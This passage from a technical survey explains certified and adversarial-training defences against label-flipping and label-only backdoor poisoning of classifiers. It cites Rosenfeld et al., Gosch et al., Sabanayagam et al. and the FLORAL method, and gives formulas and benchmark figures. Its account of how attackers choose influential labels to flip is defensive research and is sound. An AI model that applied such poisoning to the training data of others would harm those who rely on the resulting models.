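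These attacks mainly threaten methods that search for clusters, such as activation clustering and Curie. Computing the silhouette on the given labels involves no search that an attacker could disrupt, and altering one input in a class of 5,000 barely changes the average distances. Neighbourhood disagreement is more vulnerable, because a few altered inputs could replace a particular example's neighbours.

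### Guarantees from random label noise

Some defences guarantee that a prediction would stay the same if an attacker changed up to a certain number of training labels. Such a guarantee is called a certificate. These defences don't try to find the false labels.

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain a robustness guarantee by adding random noise to the labels. Conceptually, their method trains a huge number of classifiers, each on a copy of the dataset in which every label has been flipped at random with probability q, and takes a majority vote to classify each test input. Changing a few of the original labels only slightly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority.

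For two classes, suppose a share p of the classifiers votes for the winner. The prediction can't change if the number of labels the attacker flips, r, satisfies

r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q))

At a noise level of q = 0.3, a 99% majority guarantees the prediction against 4 flips, and a 99.9999% majority against 18. More noise reduces the effect of each flip but also makes the vote less one-sided.

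To guarantee a prediction against hundreds of flips, the majority must be so close to unanimous that training a sample of classifiers could never confirm it. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using a linear classifier whose output is a weighted sum of the training labels, which lets them calculate a lower bound on the majority directly. This takes about as much computation as ordinary classification. A calculation that takes more computation certifies roughly twice as many flips as the formula.

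As in an audit, the features must not come from a model trained on the suspect labels. The CIFAR-10 experiment used features learned without labels. Half the test images were both correctly classified and certified against 175 label flips, or 0.35% of the training labels. Certified accuracy stayed above chance up to 427 flips, well short of the 1,500 in the label-only backdoor.

The guarantee was more useful on a small dataset of 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. Flipping at most 23 labels could change an undefended network's prediction for more than 99% of test images. The certified classifier classified 81.3% of test images correctly with a guarantee that 23 flips would not change its prediction. The guarantee lowers accuracy on clean data; for example, the certified classifier was 94.5% accurate at telling handwritten ones from sevens, compared with 99.1% for an undefended one.

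A certificate covers every possible choice of flips, including those of an attacker who knows the defence. It also applies to test images with a backdoor trigger, because the guarantee holds for any input. But it guarantees only that the flips do not change the prediction, and the prediction from the original labels may be wrong.

### Guarantees from many separate models

Another way to get a certificate is to split the training data. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, describe the standard version, which trains a separate model on each part and takes a majority vote. Each label belongs to one part, so flipping one label can change at most one vote.

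Suppose 701 of 1,000 models vote "cat" and 200 vote "dog", with the rest spread over other classes. Each flip moves at most one vote from "cat" to "dog", which narrows the gap by two. After 250 flips, "cat" still wins by 451 to 450 at worst. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, this method has a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 flips, more than twice the number for random label noise.

The drawback is that each model learns from only 50 images. The guarantee can cover at most half as many flips as there are models, so covering 1,500 flips would take at least 3,000 models with about 17 images each.

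The problem is worse when labels are scarce. Gosch and colleagues study networks of linked items, such as research papers that cite each other, where only some items have labels. In Cora-ML, one such dataset, splitting the labels into 80 parts lowered accuracy from about 79% to about 40%. To improve the models, they have each one predict labels for more items and then train on its most confident predictions. The guarantee still holds because each model's added labels depend only on the labels in its own part.

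### Exact certificates

Certificates based on noise or voting can fail to prove that a safe prediction is safe. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) determines whether any permitted set of label flips could change a prediction. It uses the fact that an extremely wide neural network trained in a certain way behaves like an SVM. The attacker's choice of labels and the resulting training can then be written as one optimisation problem, and a solver finds the worst case.

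An attacker might be able to choose different label flips for each test item, or might have to choose a single set for the whole test. The second case is more realistic, because the defender normally trains the model once. On a two-class version of Cora-ML with 20 labelled papers, the worst single flip left 86.4% of a standard network's test predictions unchanged. That fell to 55.6% with the worst two flips and 46.8% with the worst three.

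With four flips, an attacker could change any one prediction in the test, but any single set of four would change less than 60% of them. The share of safe predictions hardly fell when a fifth flip was allowed. The researchers found similar plateaus in other datasets, but don't know the cause.

Computing the exact guarantee would take too long for a defender with 50,000 labelled photographs, because the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of labels. The experiments used only 10 or 20 labelled items per class. The guarantee is exact only for infinitely wide networks, although it holds with high probability for sufficiently wide ones.

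### Training against simulated flips

Adversarial training works on larger datasets but gives no certificate. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) introduces FLORAL, which trains an SVM against a simulated attacker. Each round, the attacker makes new flips to some of the labels that most affect the SVM's boundary, and the SVM takes a training step with those labels flipped. This should make the boundary depend less on any small set of labels.

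The test used IMDB reviews, with features from the language model RoBERTa. The attacker flipped the labels of influential reviews. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test reviews at the end of training, and includes two defences from the previous section.

| Method | No flips | 25% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORAL | 91.1% | 89.0% | 86.4% |
| Ordinary SVM | 91.1% | 88.9% | 85.8% |
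| Curie | 91.1% | 88.9% | 85.9% |
| Neighbour relabelling | 91.1% | 87.7% | 70.6% |
| RoBERTa itself | 91.1% | 86.1% | 77.2% |

FLORAL had the highest accuracy under attack and did not lower accuracy on clean data. But with 40% of labels flipped, it was only half a percentage point more accurate than the ordinary SVM, so most of its advantage over RoBERTa came from using an SVM on these features. FLORAL helped more on an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-moons, where its final accuracy with 20% of the labels flipped was 86.5%, compared with 77.1% for the ordinary SVM.

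Bal and colleagues prove that training settles into a stable state under certain conditions, but this doesn't show that the damage an attacker can do is limited. They acknowledge that the method may work less well against other attacks. They tested only attacks without triggers, so their results don't show whether the method would stop a backdoor.

A defender can't rely on a certificate that covers only training if an audit changes the data first. With neighbourhood disagreement, for example, one flipped label can change the scores of many nearby examples, and therefore which ones the audit deletes. The voting certificate would then fail, because a single flipped label could affect several models. Auditing each part separately would preserve the certificate, but if each part had 50 images from ten classes, the audit would have only about five examples of each class to compare.
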